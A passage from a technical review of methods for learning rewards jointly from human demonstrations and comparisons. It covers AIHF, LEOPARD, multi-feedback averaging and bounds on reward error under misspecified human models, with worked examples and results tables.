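With both kinds of error, the mean squared error is $0.28+0.25b^2$ for the simple average and $0.10+0.81b^2$ for the information-weighted average. The information-weighted average has the smaller error only if the bias is below about 0.56 standard errors of the comparison estimate. Collecting a hundred times as much data makes that standard error ten times smaller but does not change the bias, so a bias that was harmless in a small study can account for most of the error in a large one.

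### Joint training of language models

AIHF, short for Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, applied a joint objective to language models. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, maximised

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_R(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big)\big],\qquad \pi_R(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

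The first average is over demonstrated answers $y$ and the second is over comparisons in which people preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. The policy $\pi_R$ is the language model that would be best under the reward $R$, given a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$. Training alternates between improving the language model under the current reward and changing the reward so that demonstrated answers score higher than the model's own, and preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.

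In these formulas, the demonstration coefficient is $1/\lambda$ and the comparison coefficient is 1. Li and colleagues derive the comparison model with the same temperature as the demonstration model, but omit it from the final version. The ratio $\beta_D/\beta_C$ therefore depends on a training penalty rather than evidence about people. AIHF does not fit either coefficient, and each is constant within its source.

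The developer sets the weight $w$ by hand. Unlike changing the coefficient $\beta$, doubling $w$ doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities, because it has the same effect as including every demonstration twice. If people choose the better of two options 57% of the time and the model assumes $\beta=1$, that source implies a reward gap of 0.3 whatever its weight. With $\beta=0.3$, the implied gap would be 1.

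Li and colleagues argue that joint training gives a less noisy result than the standard recipe of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. In their example, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, and one answer wins 6 of 10 comparisons. The standard recipe produces that answer 60% of the time, because the ten comparisons alone determine the learned reward. Their joint method, AIHF, pools the demonstrations with the comparisons and produces it $56/110$, or 51%, of the time.

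This argument assumes that both sources reflect the same reward with the same coefficient. Suppose instead that demonstrators write the first answer 80% of the time out of habit, while the comparisons split evenly. AIHF then produces that answer $85/110$, or 77%, of the time, compared with 80% for the standard recipe, so pooling removes very little of the bias.

AIHF did better than the standard recipe in the experiments. In one, Li and colleagues used AIHF to train a one-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. A separate reward model gave its answers an average score of 1.17, compared with 0.71 for the standard recipe. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. But the "demonstrations" were preferred answers from comparisons between language-model outputs, so this experiment did not test how well AIHF works with clumsy or biased human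 demonstrators.

They also trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Over six standard benchmarks, AIHF averaged 64.75%, compared with 63.19% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A simpler variant that adds a demonstration term to DPO scored 64.28% with a weight of 0.0001, 63.80% with 0.001 and 63.46% with 0.01. Li and colleagues call the gain robust, since all three are above DPO, but most of it disappeared at the largest weight. (A small $w$ doesn't mean that demonstrations hardly count, because the log-likelihood of a long answer adds up over all its words.)

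The best evidence about the reward itself is a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. AIHF's reward model was right 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on the two sets of chat questions fell by about one percentage point. Demonstrations apparently supplied information about reasoning that the comparisons lacked. That is a good reason to combine the sources, but it doesn't show how to model people.

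### Ranking demonstrations above the robot's own behaviour

LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoids having to list everything a demonstrator could have done. It assumes that each good demonstration is better than anything the robot has done so far, and that each deliberately bad one is worse. People can also rank the demonstrations among themselves. For a path $\xi$ in ranking $j$, the likelihood has the factor

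$$\frac{e^{\beta_jR(\xi)}}{e^{\beta_jR(\xi)}+\sum_{\xi'\prec_j\xi}e^{\beta_jR(\xi')}},$$

where the sum covers the paths ranked below $\xi$. A comparison is a ranking of two paths, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The framework allows each person and each type of feedback to have its own $\beta_j$, but the paper does not describe how to fit them. Under its rule, feedback of the same type from the same source should have the same coefficient, so the coefficient cannot vary with difficulty. In the experiments, the number of comparisons and demonstrations also determined how much each source contributed to the loss.

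Two simpler likelihoods based on the framework of Jeon and colleagues have a flaw that LEOPARD avoids. One groups the demonstrations and computes the probability that a Boltzmann chooser would pick any of them over the robot's paths. Suppose the learned rewards are 5 and −2 for two good demonstrations and 0 for the robot's only path. The group's probability is 99.3%, so this likelihood is close to its maximum even though one good demonstration has a lower reward than the robot's path. LEOPARD gives that demonstration a probability of only 12% against the robot's path, so the fit has to raise the demonstration's reward.

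Training on the group likelihood also reinforces early reward estimates, because it raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to its current share of the group's probability. In the example, 99.9% of the increase goes to the demonstration that already has a reward of 5, even if that reward is high only because of how the network was initialized.

The other simple likelihood compares the average reward of the demonstrations with the average reward of the robot's paths, so a very high reward for one demonstration can compensate for a low reward for another. A robot that must pass through mediocre behaviour to reach good behaviour may then fail to learn, because it won't adopt the mediocre behaviour if the reward function rates it below the robot's current behaviour.

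LEOPARD guarantees that if the total loss is below $\log 2$, the learned reward orders every ranked pair as the feedback does. But if someone prefers A to B once and B to A another time, those two answers alone add at least $2\log 2$ to the loss, so the guarantee cannot apply to people who contradict themselves. For consistent people, it ensures that the reward reproduces their rankings, including any systematic mistakes.

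LEOPARD also continues to rank good demonstrations above the robot's behaviour as the robot improves. This is reasonable if the demonstrators are experts, but the robot may overtake novices, and the model will then treat the robot's better behaviour as worse. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the good demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

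In those experiments, LEOPARD beat two other ways of combining comparisons and demonstrations on all four simulated tasks. It also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use. The next table shows LEOPARD's mean true reward and standard error over 16 runs with different feedback. For the cliff task, the analysis left out up to three runs with extremely low rewards. The mixture in the third row used half as much of each type of feedback as the rows above it.

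| Feedback | Running | Grid with a cliff | Moon landing | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2630 ± 322 |
| Comparisons, good and bad demonstrations | 3640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1580 ± 296 |

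Adding comparisons to good demonstrations gave a higher average than good demonstrations alone on two tasks, though within the noise, and a lower average on the other two. The mixture is safer than comparisons alone, which failed on the cliff task, but it had no clear advantage when expert demonstrations were available.

### Averaging six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) combined more sources in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but without a joint likelihood. They simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They then trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the predictions.

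On one running task, a robot trained on the average did as well as one trained on the best single type of feedback. On a two-legged walking task, it did no better than a robot trained on the typical single type, and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues report preliminary signs that combining selected types works better than combining all six.

The main experiments used an infinite $\beta$ and did not fit a coefficient for any feedback type. Separate tests added noise to the feedback, which harmed ratings and comparisons most, while scores for groups of situations were more robust. This suggests that the best relative weights depend on how noisy people are, which a simple average does not take into account.

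Metz and colleagues also tried a weighted average, training several copies of each reward model and giving more weight to the feedback types whose copies made similar predictions. This has the same weakness as a fitted coefficient. Copies trained on consistently biased feedback will also make similar predictions, so the bias gets more weight. In the smoothness example, suppose the spread among the copies is a third as large for demonstrations as for comparisons. Weights inversely proportional to the spread then favor demonstrations 3 to 1, and the error is $0.75b$.

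A learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the robot performed. In a simulated humanoid task, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true reward, yet the robot performed nearly as well as the expert. In a four-legged robot task, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the robots performed badly. A robot's performance is therefore weak evidence about whether a combined model has recovered what people want.

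### Separate evidence for richer coefficients

AIHF, LEOPARD and the six-way average all keep reliability constant within a source, so their results don't show whether a richer model of people improves the joint estimate. Experiments with BoRaEM, TTP and REALM varied reliability between annotators but included no demonstrations, and those with ILEED and IRLEED varied it between demonstrators but included no comparisons. Gains within one source should carry over to the joint estimate if that source's remaining errors are random. If the errors are systematic, a richer model of that source can make the joint estimate worse, as in the opening example.

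Ghosal and colleagues came closer to testing this because their learner could use several types of feedback, but they fitted only one coefficient per type. A direct test would fit the joint objective twice to the same demonstrations and comparisons, once with a single fitted coefficient for each source and once with the richer model, and then compare both learned rewards with the known reward.

### How errors in the model of people affect the reward

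No model of people will be exactly right, so a richer model is worth having only if a smaller error in the model tends to produce a smaller error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied when this holds for demonstrations. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what the person does, $\pi^*$, and what the model predicts, $\tilde\pi$:

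$$D=\sum_a\pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}.$$

The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$.

Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous. It shows that for any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

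Their example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ near 0 means the person wants low numbers and $\theta$ near 1 means they want high ones. If the learner sees the person pick 0.9, it infers that they want high numbers. But suppose people who want low numbers are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. This changes less than 0.1% of their choices, so the model still describes them almost perfectly, but the learner infers the opposite of what they want when it sees one of them pick 0.9.

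Such a person is very contrived, since the bias has to coincide exactly with the observed action. Someone with an unusual liking for 0.9 would probably also like 0.91. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases. They require the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that its graph curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make that action more likely again. Then

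$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D],$$

where the average on the right is over the situations that the person visits.

For example, suppose a person chooses between two options whose features differ by 1. The true weight is 1 and the person has $\beta=0.7$, but the learner assumes $\beta=1$. The person picks the better option 67% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 73% at the true weight, so the divergence is about 0.01. With unlimited data, the learner infers a weight of 0.7, an error of 0.3. If the learner knows that the weight lies between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.11, and the theorem limits the error to 0.42. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the divergence reduces this limit by about 30%.

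The bound is less useful with several unknown features. For a Boltzmann choice with a linear reward, the curvature is the Fisher information, and a choice between two options provides information about only one trade-off. The curvature is zero in all other directions, so no positive $c$ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. A choice from a large set of varied options can satisfy the condition, but $c$ is small if the person has a low coefficient or the choice is very predictable.

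Hong and colleagues also derive limits on $D$ for particular biases. If the person and the model discount the future by $\gamma^*$ and $\tilde\gamma$, there are $|A|$ actions and rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s[D]\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

This limit is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 9, but the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that predicts random choice is only 1.6.

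These results seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about small mistakes in discounting because the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem's worst cases use huge rewards that cancel out, whereas Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that the data identify a single reward. Their assumptions may hold for a small set of well-understood features, but probably not for a neural network trained on text.

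In their simulations, the reward error grew smoothly with the divergence and was small whenever the divergence was small. The first tests used three grid worlds in which only the reward for reaching the goal was unknown. The simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or discounted the future too steeply. Later tests used a moon-landing game in which the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

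Ten people then played the landing game. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they mixed more of this policy into a model of a near-optimal pilot, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

This is encouraging, but each improved model was partly correct. Adding short-sightedness or risk aversion to a model may not bring it closer to real behaviour. Each test also had only one unknown number, so a wrong model could not distort a trade-off between features, which is the main danger in a joint fit.

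### When a more detailed model gives a better reward

A smaller divergence lowers the limit on the reward error, but the error itself may still increase. Better predictions improve the reward estimate only if they are better for the choices that provide information about the reward. Suppose that 90% of a person's choices are between equally good routes, and the person goes left 80% of the time out of habit. The other 10% are between options with a reward gap of 1, and the person has $\beta=1$. A simple model with $\beta=1$ and no habit predicts the routes badly, with an average divergence of 0.17, but gives the correct reward gap. A detailed model that includes the habit but assumes $\beta=2$ has an average divergence of 0.008, but gives a reward gap of 0.5.

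Correcting for a systematic bias can help even if the assumed size is wrong. In the opening example, if the model assumes the demonstrations have bias $d$ when the true bias is $b$, a bias of $b-d$ remains. This is smaller in magnitude than $b$ if $d$ has the same sign as $b$ and is less than twice as large. With $b=-1$ and demonstrations supplying 90% of the information, assuming a bias of −0.5 halves the error from 0.9 to 0.45, while assuming +0.5 raises it to 1.35. This fits Chan and colleagues' results for biases of the wrong strength.

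If the direction is unknown, the model can estimate the demonstrators' bias along with the reward. If the size of the bias is unrestricted, this removes the error from the joint estimate, but the demonstrations then provide no information about smoothness. A compromise is to penalise large biases, as IRLEED does. The table gives the mean squared error of the smoothness weight when the estimates from comparisons and demonstrations have variances of 1 and 1/9. The penalty assumes that biases are typically of size 1.

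| Model of the demonstrators | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.34 |
| Penalised bias | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Unrestricted bias | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simple model is better than the unrestricted one when the bias is below about 1.05 standard errors of the comparison estimate. The penalised model loses some accuracy when demonstrators are unbiased, but avoids most of the error that badly biased demonstrators would cause. It works here only because the comparisons give accurate information about smoothness.
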